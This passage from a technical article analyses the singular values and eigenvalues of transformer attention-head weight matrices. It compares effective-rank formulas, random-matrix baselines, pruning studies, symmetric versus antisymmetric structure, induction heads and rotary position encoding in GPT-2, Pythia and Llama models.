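which has the same eigenvalues as W^T W. The singular values are the square roots of those eigenvalues, so W' and W share them. P can send the head's output to any set of perpendicular directions and R can make it read from any other set. Conversely, any two matrices of the same shape with the same singular values differ only by such a P and R. A 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64 has 64 × (768 + 768 − 64) = 94,208 degrees of freedom, and the singular values account for 64 of them.

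The singular values of a QK matrix do not determine which tokens the head attends to. Suppose a and b are two residual stream vectors of equal length, say for "Paris" and for a comma. The reflection R = I − 2ww^T, where w is a − b scaled to length 1, swaps them. The matrix W_QK R has the same singular values as W_QK, but a head that uses it gives "Paris" the score that the original head gave the comma, for every query.

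The singular values limit how strongly the head can act. No input of length 1 can produce an output longer than σ_1, the largest singular value. If we keep only the k largest terms of the SVD, the output for an input of length 1 changes by at most σ_(k+1). Three directions are therefore enough to closely approximate a head whose singular values are almost zero after the third. The bound on this change holds for every input and follows from the weights alone, but it is weak when the discarded values are smaller than the rest without being close to zero.

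### Formulas for effective rank

In practice most spectra lie between these extremes, and researchers summarise them with an effective rank. Rank itself doesn't help, because it can be the same for every head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* found that the weight matrices of every head in GPT-2 small have rank 64, so every W_QK and W_OV in the model also has rank 64.

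The formulas below are all in use. The first column of results is for a head with one singular value equal to 10 and 63 equal to 1, and the last column is for a head with ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

| Effective rank | Formula | One 10, 63 ones | Ten ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of entropy, singular values | exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), p_i = σ_i / Σσ | 53 | 10 |
| 90% energy threshold | smallest k with σ_1² + … + σ_k² ≥ 0.9 Σσ² | 48 | 9 |
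| Squared sum over sum of squares | (Σσ)² / Σσ² | 33 | 10 |
| Exponential of entropy, squared singular values | exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), p_i = σ_i² / Σσ² | 9.7 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 2.6 | 10 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ_1² | 1.6 | 10 |

The formulas nearly agree for the head with ten equal values, but their results range from 1.6 to 53 for the other head, which has one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1. The sum of its squared singular values, or energy, is 100 + 63 = 163. It takes the large value and 47 of the small ones to reach 90 per cent of the energy, or 146.7. The participation ratio gives the small values much less weight because it uses the sum of fourth powers, to which the large value contributes 10,000 and the 63 small values together contribute 63.

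No conversion factor can reconcile the formulas, because they also give different answers about which head has the higher rank. The head with one large value has the higher rank by the energy threshold (48 against 9) but the lower by the participation ratio (2.6 against 10). A count of singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest is even less stable. For the same head, the count is 64 with a cut-off of 10 per cent and 1 with a cut-off of 11 per cent.

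A reported effective rank is also hard to interpret without its formula, because sources use the same names for different measures. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) defines effective rank as (Σσ)² / Σσ². *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post on GPT-2 and several larger models, writes λ for the squared singular value and defines the participation ratio as (Σλ)² / Σλ². The two formulas look the same but give 33 and 2.6 for the example. (The post once mistakenly equates the matrix's total energy with Σλ² instead of Σλ.) *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses "participation ratio" for the exponential of the entropy, which would be 9.7. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) also uses an entropy, but of the unsquared values, which gives 53.

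The formulas also give conflicting results on real data. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) computed the attention weights of GPT-2's heads on passages of 1,024 tokens. It then made artificial weights by placing the singular values of each head's attention scores on the diagonal of a matrix of zeros and applying the same mask and softmax. The real weights look far more concentrated than the artificial ones by stable rank (median 1.18 versus 27.51), but far less concentrated by entropy-based rank (median 314 versus 95). Because the real and artificial scores have the same singular values, the comparison also tests how much those values determine about the attention weights.

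A large part of a QK matrix may have no effect on attention, and no choice of formula corrects for this. In the example with one singular value of 10, suppose the large term adds the same number to every key's score. The head then attends exactly as if it had 63 equal directions, but its participation ratio is 2.6.

### Cliffs that come from the plot

Some sudden drops in a plot of a head's singular values have nothing to do with what the head has learned, so a drop alone does not reliably separate the head's real directions from the rest.

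The most common mistake is plotting too many singular values, which produced the misleading 2022 plot of an OV matrix in GPT-2 medium. Standard software returns 768 singular values for W_QK in GPT-2 small, but, as *SVD-Attention* (2026) explains, at most d_head = 64 of them can be nonzero. The curve therefore drops after the 64th value for every head, trained or untrained. Dividing an effective rank by 768 instead of 64 is a similar mistake, because a head that uses all 64 of its directions equally then appears to use only 8 per cent of them.

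Low numerical precision can also produce a cliff. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) computed the singular values of a matrix of GPT-2 small's final hidden vectors from 10,000 queries. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the vectors seemed to occupy only 757 of the 768 dimensions. In 64-bit precision they occupied all 768, though about a dozen singular values were much smaller than the rest. This test used activations, but weights stored in 16 bits can have the same problem.

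Some programs find singular values by computing the eigenvalues of W^T W, which makes rounding error worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, this can lose any singular value below roughly a few ten-thousandths of the largest one. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* reports that the largest squared singular value of W_QK is about 4 times the smallest for most heads in GPT-2. In GPT-2 medium and some Pythia models the ratio is orders of magnitude larger, and in the most extreme cases it reaches the millions. The post leaves open whether those cases are numerical artefacts. A ratio of a million between squared singular values is a ratio of a thousand between the singular values themselves, so 32-bit arithmetic could plausibly be the cause if the calculation squares the matrix. Repeating the calculation in 64 bits would be an easy check, though it can't restore precision missing from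 the stored weights.

### What a random matrix looks like

To judge whether a spectrum is steep or an effective rank low, we need to know what a matrix that has learned nothing would give. Marchenko and Pastur worked this out in 1967 for a large matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, nearly all its singular values lie between

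s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n)),

and their distribution between these edges follows a fixed curve, the Marchenko-Pastur law. For a single head's W_K in GPT-2 small, which is 64 by 768, the edges are 0.71 and 1.29 times s√n. For a square matrix they are 0 and 2 times s√n. If we stack the W_K matrices of all 12 heads in a layer, we get a 768-by-768 matrix, and its singular values fall smoothly almost to zero before any training at all.

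W_QK needs a different baseline, because its entries are not independent even when those of W_Q and W_K are. Its nonzero squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the 64-by-64 matrix (W_Q W_Q^T)(W_K W_K^T). With the average eigenvalue scaled to 1, the variance is m/n = 1/12 for each factor and about 2/12 for the product, because multiplying the factors combines their scatter.

| Random weights, GPT-2 small's dimensions | One matrix (W_K) | Product (W_QK) |
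|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest singular value, relative to the root mean square | 0.71 and 1.29 | 0.61 and 1.43 |
| Participation ratio, out of 64 | 59 | 55 |

If the single-matrix curve is scaled to a random W_QK, about five of the matrix's 64 squared singular values fall above the curve's upper edge, so a researcher using that curve might report five learned directions in an untrained head. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* found the same widening at the top of the spectrum in simulations with GPT-2's dimensions.

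The squared singular values of a random square matrix reach 4 times their average, and those of a product of two such matrices reach 6.75 times. This gap shrinks as the matrices become less square. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics* (2025) applies Marchenko-Pastur measures, including a count of outliers, to the product W_Q W_K^T of a whole layer. Unless the cutoff for outliers accounts for the product, some of the outliers counted could also arise from random weights.

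Earlier work made the same mistake with attention weights. It treated the entries of a random head's attention matrix as independent and concluded that the squared singular values follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2025) proves that they do not, and explains that the scores within a head are dependent because they all come from the same queries and keys.

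*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* reports that most GPT-2 heads have QK matrices with a participation ratio close to the value for random weights. The clearest exceptions are in the earliest layers, such as head 0 in layer 1, which has a few singular values far above the rest. Larger models have lower participation ratios relative to their head dimension, and the shape of the matrices doesn't explain this trend. If the head dimension is the model's width divided by the number of heads h, a random W_QK has a participation ratio of about h/(h + 2) of the maximum, which rises with h. With random weights, a model with 40 heads per layer should therefore be closer to the maximum than GPT-2 small.

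The spectrum does not support the post's suggestions that larger models have more specialised heads and that a high participation ratio produces diffuse attention. For example, a head that attends only to earlier copies of the current token can have a QK matrix with 64 equal singular values, which gives the highest possible participation ratio. Its attention can still be as sharp as we like, because multiplying W_QK by 10 sharpens the attention without changing the ratio.

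### Outliers and bulk

Researchers also use the Marchenko-Pastur law to sort a trained matrix's singular values into learned signal, above the law's upper edge, and random noise, below it. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 models in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. They treated each layer's query, key, value and output matrices separately, with all heads stacked together, then deleted singular values and measured the drop in performance.

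In Mistral-7B, deleting all 112,458 values above the threshold reduced accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 0.627 to 0.269, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. In LLaMA-1-7B, deleting 139,423 randomly chosen values from below the threshold lowered accuracy by 6 points on MMLU but by only 0.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the values above the threshold carry the dominant part of what the model has learned, and that those below it are not purely noise.

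The threshold itself is doubtful. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. For a square matrix this gives half the median. The Marchenko-Pastur edge is four times the variance, so the threshold is twice the median. But in a purely random square matrix, about 31 per cent of the squared singular values are above that threshold, and they hold about 72 per cent of the energy. In the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, 37 per cent of the values were above it, with 88 per cent of the energy. Random weights would probably have produced most of these "outliers" too. Dewage and colleagues say that their formula differs slightly from the exact median, but for square matrices the difference is large.

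The experiment therefore compares deleting large singular values with deleting the same number of small ones, and unsurprisingly the large ones matter more. Removing equal amounts of energy in each case would better test whether the edge separates signal from noise.

One of their results, however, shows that singular values below the noise threshold can matter. LLaMA-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Deleting 7,013 randomly chosen singular values below the threshold in its value matrices, roughly a quarter of those available, cut MMLU accuracy from 0.660 to 0.254.

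A head can have learned something even if its spectrum fits the Marchenko-Pastur law perfectly. For example, W_OV could be the sum of σ_k u_k u_k^T, where the u_k are any 64 perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream and the σ_k are the singular values of a random matrix. The spectrum is then the same as that of noise, but the nonzero eigenvalues are all positive, so the head copies whatever it reads along those directions and W_OV has a copying score of 1.

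### Small singular values

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) used BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1 8B to test whether the largest singular values carry a head's function, which would make the small ones safe to discard. They compared the singular values of each weight matrix, again with a layer's heads stacked together, with the Marchenko-Pastur law. They then checked whether the singular vectors line up with the principal components of the activations that the matrix receives on real text, by recording each singular vector's largest dot product with any principal component.

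The alignment between singular vectors and activations was weak where the spectrum followed the random law and much stronger where it departed from it. In several matrices, the departure and the stronger alignment occurred at both ends of the spectrum. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the singular vectors with the smallest singular values had dot products above 0.5 with a principal component, which is large in a space of 768 dimensions. Llama's key and value matrices are not square, and some of their singular values also lay below the lower edge of the random law. The corresponding singular vectors aligned with the activations.

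Whether a small singular value is informative depends partly on the matrix's shape. Random square matrices have many singular values near zero, so finding one in a trained square matrix tells us little. A random matrix that is much wider than it is tall has none near zero, so if a trained matrix of that shape has one, training has probably shrunk that direction relative to the others. A single head's matrices are much wider than they are tall, so a very small value among a matrix's 64 singular values deserves attention.

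Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups by size. They then deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type and measured how much perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose on a collection of books. Deleting the largest tenth hurt most for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, the damage declined steadily with the size of the deleted singular values. For the MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting groups from the middle. The paper's claim that small singular values matter therefore applies more to MLPs than to attention heads, at least in Pythia before any fine-tuning.

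Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they deleted the smallest tenth of singular values from all matrices before fine-tuning, final accuracy stayed within the error bars of five random seeds. When they deleted them after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. This may explain why one earlier study found small singular values essential while another improved models by removing them. The first study had fine-tuned before pruning, and the second had not fine-tuned at all.

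*Small Singular Values Matter*, the version published at NeurIPS 2025, adds that the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning experiment removed values from attention and MLP matrices together, so it does not show how much of the damage came from the heads. Still, anyone studying a model fine-tuned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests should test the effect of dropping the smallest singular values before relying on the rest.

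Some small models can fail at their task even when a low-rank approximation keeps most of the energy in their weight changes. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers with two or four layers to add, multiply and sum squares modulo 97. He took the change in each weight matrix between the start and end of training and kept only the directions with the largest singular values. With 50 directions per matrix, which held about 88 per cent of the energy, accuracy was no better than guessing. It began to recover only at around 80 to 100 directions.

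The runs differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, but the entropy of the spectrum was about the same in all of them. When Xu cut the smallest model's matrices to 64 directions each, accuracy ranged from 67 per cent with the weakest weight decay to 3.5 per cent with the strongest. Models with similarly shaped spectra therefore differed greatly in how well they tolerated truncation. Xu truncated all the attention and MLP matrices at once, so small errors could build up from layer to layer, and a single head might tolerate much more truncation on its own.

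### Sorting heads by the shape of their QK spectrum

Even if a spectrum doesn't determine what a head does, it could still be a useful label, because similar training might give heads with similar roles similar spectra. *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* (2025) takes a step toward such labels by grouping the heads of the dense text models in the Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, which range from under a billion to 405 billion parameters, without running any of them.

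For each head, the author computes the squared singular values of W_QK from a small matrix. If the SVDs of the two weight matrices are W_Q = U_Q Σ_Q V_Q^T and W_K = U_K Σ_K V_K^T, then

W_QK = V_Q (Σ_Q U_Q^T U_K Σ_K) V_K^T,

and the matrix in brackets, which is only d_head by d_head, has the same nonzero singular values as W_QK. (Unlike reversing the order of a product, this shortcut is valid for singular values, because V_Q and V_K have perpendicular columns of length 1.) The author divides the squared values by their mean, sorts them into a histogram with 24 bins, and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the histograms into six groups. The average histogram of each group closely fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves with a shape parameter α and a scale parameter θ.

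The two gamma parameters probably give less information about each group than their number suggests, because normalization ties them together. The mean of a gamma distribution is αθ, and dividing by the mean sets it to 1, so θ must be 1/α. The variance is then also 1/α, and the participation ratio is d_head × α/(α + 1). If the fit is good, a group's α is therefore equivalent to its typical participation ratio. A random W_QK with GPT-2 small's dimensions has a variance of about 1/6, which would correspond to an α of about 6. This baseline depends on the ratio of model width to head dimension, so the same α can mean different things in models of different sizes.

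The six groups also partly reflect the author's choices. K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, even when the heads vary continuously, and the author picked six groups and 24 bins because they made the clearest pictures. A sharper test would check whether the same heads stay together when the number of groups changes, or whether there are gaps between the groups.

Most importantly, nobody has yet connected the groups with what the heads do. The author lists this as the next step and guesses that heads with low α might write strongly to the output, while heads with high α might collect information at particular positions. The post's second scheme, which tracks averages by layer, hasn't been connected with what the heads do either. In Llama 3.1 405B, layers 33 to 48 have unusually thin-tailed spectra, and the author suggests either that these layers are not fully trained or that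 they perform many functions depending on context, but the spectrum fits both explanations. One could test the groups by measuring the roles of a few hundred heads independently, for example with induction scores on repeated random text, and checking whether the groups predict those roles better than layer number alone.

### What theory says about spectra and training

The case for studying spectra is stronger when the question is how a head was trained and how well it has learned its task. The clearest link between training and the spectrum is weight decay. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared entries of W_Q and W_K, but the model's output depends only on their product, W_QK. A term of W_QK with singular value 4 can come from scaling factors of 2 and 2, with a penalty of ½(2² + 2²) = 4, or from factors of 4 and 1, with a penalty of ½(4² + 1²) = 8.5. The even split always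 has the smallest penalty, which equals the singular value. Weight decay on the two matrices therefore acts as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of W_QK, known as the nuclear norm. This penalty pushes small singular values all the way to zero, which favours low-rank heads.

In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified head whose queries and keys use the same matrix. The head learns, with weight decay, to imitate a target head from noisy examples whose tokens are random Gaussian vectors. The researchers derived formulas for the test error and all the singular values of the trained matrix, in the limit where the dimension is large and the number of examples grows as its square. Simulations with 100 and 200 dimensions matched the predictions.

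Roughly, the learned spectrum is the target's spectrum blurred by noise, with a constant subtracted from every value and anything negative set to zero. If the blurred values are 3, 1 and 0.2 and the constant is 0.5, the head learns 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Its rank is 2, though the target's is 3. With more data the blur shrinks, and a group of large values separates from the rest. When the target's values follow a power law, the head learns each direction once the amount of data passes that direction's threshold, strongest first. The error then falls as a power of the amount of data, as is commonly seen in large models.

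In this setting the spectrum does measure how much the head has learned. Other theory covers how spectra change during training. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, Chen and Luo analyse simplified transformers that train in two stages, with the weights collapsing to low rank at the end. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities* (2026) links a falling stable rank of the weights to unstable training, so the spectrum may be worth monitoring as an early warning of instability.

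These theories reveal little about what a particular head does. The formulas of Boncoraglio and colleagues show why, since they depend on the target head only through the distribution of its eigenvalues. Gaussian tokens have the same distribution in every direction, so rotating the target changes which tokens it attends to without changing the learned spectrum or the test error. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theory of how copying heads emerge, starts from Gaussian W_Q and W_K, so it has the same symmetry before any data and gives W_QK and −W_QK the same probability, although one may attend to exactly the tokens that the other avoids.

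## Eigenvalues of the QK matrix, token position and earlier heads

W_QK and −W_QK have the same singular values, but their eigenvalues have opposite signs. Suppose p is a unit eigenvector of W_QK with eigenvalue λ. If the querying token and the attended token both have the residual vector p, the attention score is p^T W_QK p = λ. A positive eigenvalue therefore raises the attention score between tokens that are alike along p, and a negative one lowers it. For most pairs of tokens, which are not alike, it helps to divide the matrix into two parts.

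### What each part of the matrix can express

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part A, which equals minus its transpose:

S = (W_QK + W_QK^T)/2 and A = (W_QK − W_QK^T)/2.

For two residual vectors x and y, the score is x^T W_QK y when x is the query and y^T W_QK x when y is. The average of the two scores is x^T S y, where S is the symmetric part of W_QK, and half their difference is x^T A y, where A is the antisymmetric part. S adds the same amount to both scores, and A determines which is higher. Because x^T A x is always 0, a token's score with a copy of itself depends only on S.

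Matching similar content needs only S, but a one-way rule needs both S and A. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors that mark verbs and nouns, and let W_QK = u v^T, so that verbs attend to nouns with a score of 1 and nouns attend to verbs with a score of 0. S alone gives 1/2 in both directions, so nouns would attend to verbs as much as verbs attend to nouns. A alone gives 1/2 from verb to noun and −1/2 from noun to verb, so nouns would avoid verbs.

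The symmetric part S of W_QK has only real eigenvalues, and the antisymmetric part A has only imaginary or zero ones. W_QK can have complex eigenvalues only if A is nonzero, but a large A does not guarantee them, so how antisymmetric a head is does not determine how complex its eigenvalues are. For example, if W_QK = u v^T with u and v orthogonal, A accounts for half of the squared Frobenius norm, yet all the eigenvalues of W_QK are zero.

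Neither answer gives the direction of attention, so one has to look at the vectors to find it. Transposing u v^T to v u^T makes nouns attend to verbs but changes neither the spectra nor the size of A. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes the same point about measures computed from the singular values of a head's attention matrix.

The training objective affects the balance between S and A. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) shows that each pair of tokens changes W_QK by a multiple of x_i x_j^T, where token j helps to predict token i. Models like BERT predict hidden words from both sides, so each token in a pair also helps to predict the other. The two updates are roughly transposes of each other, so their sum is roughly symmetric. GPT-style models predict only forwards and lack the second update. Across families that include BERT, GPT, Llama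 3 and Mistral, the models trained to predict from both sides had more symmetric matrices. These measurements cover whole layers, so they don't show what any one head does.

The symmetric part, S, still matters more than the antisymmetric part in GPT-style models. In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) removed either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part of the scores from all 720 heads of GPT-2 Large at once. Removing the antisymmetric part raised perplexity from 14 to 985, and removing the symmetric part raised it to 12,034, so the model needs both.

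This dependence partly reflects what training happened to produce. Jamil and Kapadia trained a model whose scores between different tokens were purely antisymmetric, with one learned number per token that lowered the token's score for itself. Its perplexity was 31.1, compared with 27.9 for an ordinary model of the same size.

### A head that avoids its own token

Head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small shows what S can do by itself. In this head, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "blue" and "green", but no token attends to itself or to other copies of itself. If the text contains no other member of a token's category, the token attends to the start of the text.

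A researcher who studied this head replaced the output of each earlier component with its average, one component at a time. Only the token embedding and the first MLP mattered. Averaging out the position vectors or the first layer's attention had almost no effect, so the head's scores depend on the tokens and not their positions. The researcher could therefore compute the scores for all pairs of tokens from the weights. The score was highest for nearly identical pairs, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

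S reproduced the whole pattern, and A added very little, although A is not a small matrix (its largest singular value is 1.35, against 1.86 for S). If p_i are the eigenvectors of S, the score between x and y is

x^T S y = Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)(p_i · y).

Suppose the first eigenvector marks animals, with eigenvalue 1, and the second separates dogs from cats, with eigenvalue −2. Let "dog" be (1, 1) and "cat" be (1, −1) along these two directions. Then "dog" scores 1 − 2 = −1 with itself and 1 + 2 = 3 with "cat". A colour word with no component along either direction scores 0 with both. The positive eigenvalue raises the scores between animals, and the negative one lowers each animal's score with itself.

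The researcher found that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues examined were negative and took this as the basis of the behaviour. But about half the eigenvalues of a random matrix's symmetric part are also negative, so the count doesn't explain the behaviour. For the negative eigenvalues to explain it, they have to belong to directions that separate members of the same category.

In a further test, the researcher multiplied all the negative eigenvalues by a constant and recomputed the table. As the constant fell from 1.1 to 0 to −0.5, tokens scored increasingly highly with themselves. This had to happen, since a token's score with itself is Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)², and lowering the constant can only raise the terms with negative eigenvalues. The categories also remained, which is more informative. The test changed a table of scores, not the running model, so it doesn't show how the head affects predictions.

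### Random matrices look directional

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* uses two measures of how directional a head is. The antisymmetric share is ‖A‖/‖W_QK‖, using the same norm as the composition score. The rotation score is Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|, where λ ranges over the eigenvalues of W_QK.

For a random matrix, the antisymmetric part A has about 0.707 of the matrix's norm. Two entries a and b that mirror each other across the diagonal together contribute (a + b)²/2 to ‖S‖² and (a − b)²/2 to ‖A‖². If a and b are independent with mean zero, these contributions are equal on average, so A holds half the squared norm and its share of the norm is 1/√2. The rotation score would be 2/π, or 0.64, if the eigenvalues pointed in all directions equally, but some eigenvalues of a random real matrix are exactly real, which lowers the score. In the study, the score was 0.608 for matrices with the singular values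 of GPT-2 small's heads and random directions.

A head with an antisymmetric share of 0.6 is more symmetric than chance, though without these baselines it might be called strongly directional. In GPT-2 small, 141 of the 144 heads differ from the random value by more than two standard deviations on at least one measure.

The baseline also changes when the measurement uses text. Jamil and Kapadia measured the ratio of the antisymmetric to the symmetric part of the score matrix on six passages and found medians below 0.7 in the GPT-2 models and 0.39 in Pythia-410M. A random W_QK can also give a ratio below 1 here, because the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the score between two vectors that point the same way, and residual vectors often share a large common component. If p is the participation ratio of the passage's residual vectors, the expected ratio for a random W_QK is roughly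 √((p − 1)/(p + 1)), which is 0.58 for p = 2. Without that baseline, a ratio below 1 is weak evidence that training made the heads symmetric. Their finding that every head's score matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part is also weak evidence, since almost any random matrix of that size has one.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* then correlates the spectral measures with standard scores for three types of head in GPT-2 small.

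| Head type | What it attends to | Antisymmetric share | Share of positive eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the token just before | +0.47 | −0.63 |
| Duplicate-token | earlier copies of the current token | −0.59 | +0.59 |
| Induction | the token after an earlier copy | −0.50 | +0.57 |

The first two rows make sense, since the previous-token rule has a direction and the duplicate-token rule is plain matching. The preregistered prediction was that induction heads would look directional, because they attend to the token after a match, but they look like duplicate-token heads.

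### Why induction heads look like plain matching

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. At the second "Harry", an induction head attends to "Potter". It can find "Potter" because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already attended from "Potter" back to "Harry" and written information about "Harry" into the residual stream at "Potter". If W_OV is that earlier head's OV matrix, the relevant part of the induction head's score is

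x_i^T W_QK W_OV x_(j−1),

which compares the current token with the token just before the candidate. The earlier head's attention pattern supplies the step of one position, and the product W_QK W_OV only has to match like with like.

Elhage and colleagues computed the strongly positive QK scores of their induction heads from this product, with the earlier head multiplied in. They point out that the positive sign wasn't guaranteed, because they had picked these heads for how strongly the matrices interact, and a strong interaction could equally have had negative eigenvalues. In the 2026 study, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, the best-known previous-token head, overlapped more with each of three induction heads than any other earlier head did. There were 59 other earlier heads for two of the induction heads and 71 for the third.

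The shifted key explains why W_QK needn't encode position, but it doesn't fully explain why W_QK is symmetric. The earlier head could store "the previous token was Harry" along a direction p_Harry perpendicular to e_Harry, the direction for "this token is Harry". The induction head's matrix would then be the sum of e_k p_k^T over all tokens k, which, like the verb and noun example, is one-way and has only zero eigenvalues. For W_QK to be symmetric, the two kinds of information must at least partly share directions.

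If a head does use separate directions, removing A should leave it unable to tell the right token from the one two places earlier. For example, if a text contains "Z A B" and later "Z A", the head should attend from the second "A" to "B", whose previous token was "A". With only S, "B" gets half its former score, and the first "Z" gets the same score because it matches the token just before the second "A".

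This may be what happens in head 1 of layer 5, though the study did not test it. Replacing that head's W_QK with its symmetric part raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77. The next largest effect was for head 11 in layer 4, where the loss rose by about half. For each of the other two induction heads, the loss rose by only about 0.03. On ordinary text, removing A from a single head never raised the loss by more than 0.02. Summed over all heads, the increase from removing S was 6.7 times the increase from removing A (2.60 against 0.39).

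None of the spectral measures predicted which heads would need A. The antisymmetric share, the rotation score, the total imaginary part of the eigenvalues and the size of A all correlated with the damage at about 0.1 or less. Heads can back each other up, so the damage from changing one head probably depends on the others, and the head's own matrix doesn't describe them.

### Rotary encoding and the missing half of the rule

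GPT-2's position vectors are part of the residual stream, so position passes through W_QK like any other content. Rotary encoding instead divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between positions i and j, before scaling, is

x_i^T W_Q^T R^(j−i) W_K x_j,

where R rotates each plane by that plane's own angle. In the standard version, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

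In one plane, let the query be (q_1, q_2), the key (k_1, k_2) and the relative rotation φ. Multiplying out gives

cos φ (q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) + sin φ (q_2 k_1 − q_1 k_2).

The first bracket, summed over all planes, is what W_QK computes. The second bracket doesn't appear in W_QK, and it is the only term that distinguishes a token three places back from one three places ahead. Two heads can therefore have the same QK matrix and attend quite differently. For example, swapping a fast plane with a slow one in both W_Q and W_K leaves W_QK unchanged, but a part of the attention score that depended on exact distance now hardly changes over hundreds of tokens.

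A previous-token head is easy to build this way. Suppose a single plane turns by 1 radian per token, every key is (1, 0), and every query is that same vector turned back by 1 radian. The score for a token d places back is then cos(d − 1), which is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for both the current token and the one two places back. It is also 0.96 for the token seven places back, so the head needs several planes that turn at different speeds.

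Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that such a construction can make attention to the previous token as sharp as desired. A head with no position information can't do this, because when a text repeats one token, all the keys are identical and so are all the scores. In Google's Gemma 7B, they found heads that attend only to the previous token or only to the current one, and that rely mostly on the fastest planes. In most other heads, the queries and keys are longest in the slowest planes, where distance barely affects the score.

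The same construction explains why position can produce complex eigenvalues in W_QK. If W_K leaves the plane unchanged and W_Q rotates it back by 1 radian, the corresponding block of W_QK is a rotation by 1 radian, with eigenvalues 0.54 ± 0.84i. Other schemes don't need complex eigenvalues. With learned position vectors, a head can attend to the previous token using the symmetric rule "attend to neighbouring positions", since a GPT-style model can't attend to the next token. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance directly from the attention score, so W_QK need not encode position.

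*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tested this on seven models. In each model, it ranked the rotation scores of the five heads that attend most to the previous token among those of all the model's heads, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

| Model | Position scheme | Median rank of the top five previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.23 |
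| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary, a quarter of the dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, a quarter of the dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, all dimensions | 0.79 |

The rotary models separate completely from the others, whether one takes the top one, three or ten heads. With three rotary models out of seven, a perfect separation would arise by chance 1 time in 35, so this is about as strong as evidence from so few models could be. However, two of the three rotary models belong to one family, and only one model uses ALiBi.

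Under rotary encoding, the strong previous-token heads have rotation scores of about 0.61, the same as an untrained head. The other heads have become less rotational, with medians of 0.40 to 0.45, so the previous-token heads stand out because they stayed rotational. Correlations over all the heads in a model don't separate the position-encoding schemes either. After controlling for the antisymmetric share, the rotation score still correlates with previous-token attention in OPT, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, but the association comes from heads that hardly attend to the previous token.

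A better test is to change the head itself. The study did this by setting the sine term to zero in each head of the three rotary models, one head at a time. In the example above, this leaves cos 1 × cos d, which is 0.54 for the current token and 0.29 for the previous one, so the head would wrongly favour the current token.

| Model | Head with the largest effect | Induction loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
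| Pythia-410M | layer 5, head 2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | layer 1, head 11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | layer 14, head 26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Each of these heads ranked first or second in its model for attention to the previous token. The loss moved by less than 0.01 for 92 to 99 per cent of heads, including other strong previous-token heads. A researcher can shortlist position heads from their rotary planes without running the model, but still has to intervene to learn which of them the induction circuit uses.

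### Does the spectrum come before the behaviour?

If the rotation appeared in a head's weights before the head began to work, it could be an early sign of what the head will become. The study followed Pythia-410M and Pythia-160M through 22 public training checkpoints each. Every head started at the random baseline. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the head that became the previous-token head increased its attention on the previous token from 0.37 to 0.95. Over the same steps, its rank on a measure of the sine term rose from 0.03 or 0.04 to between 0.90 and 0.99.

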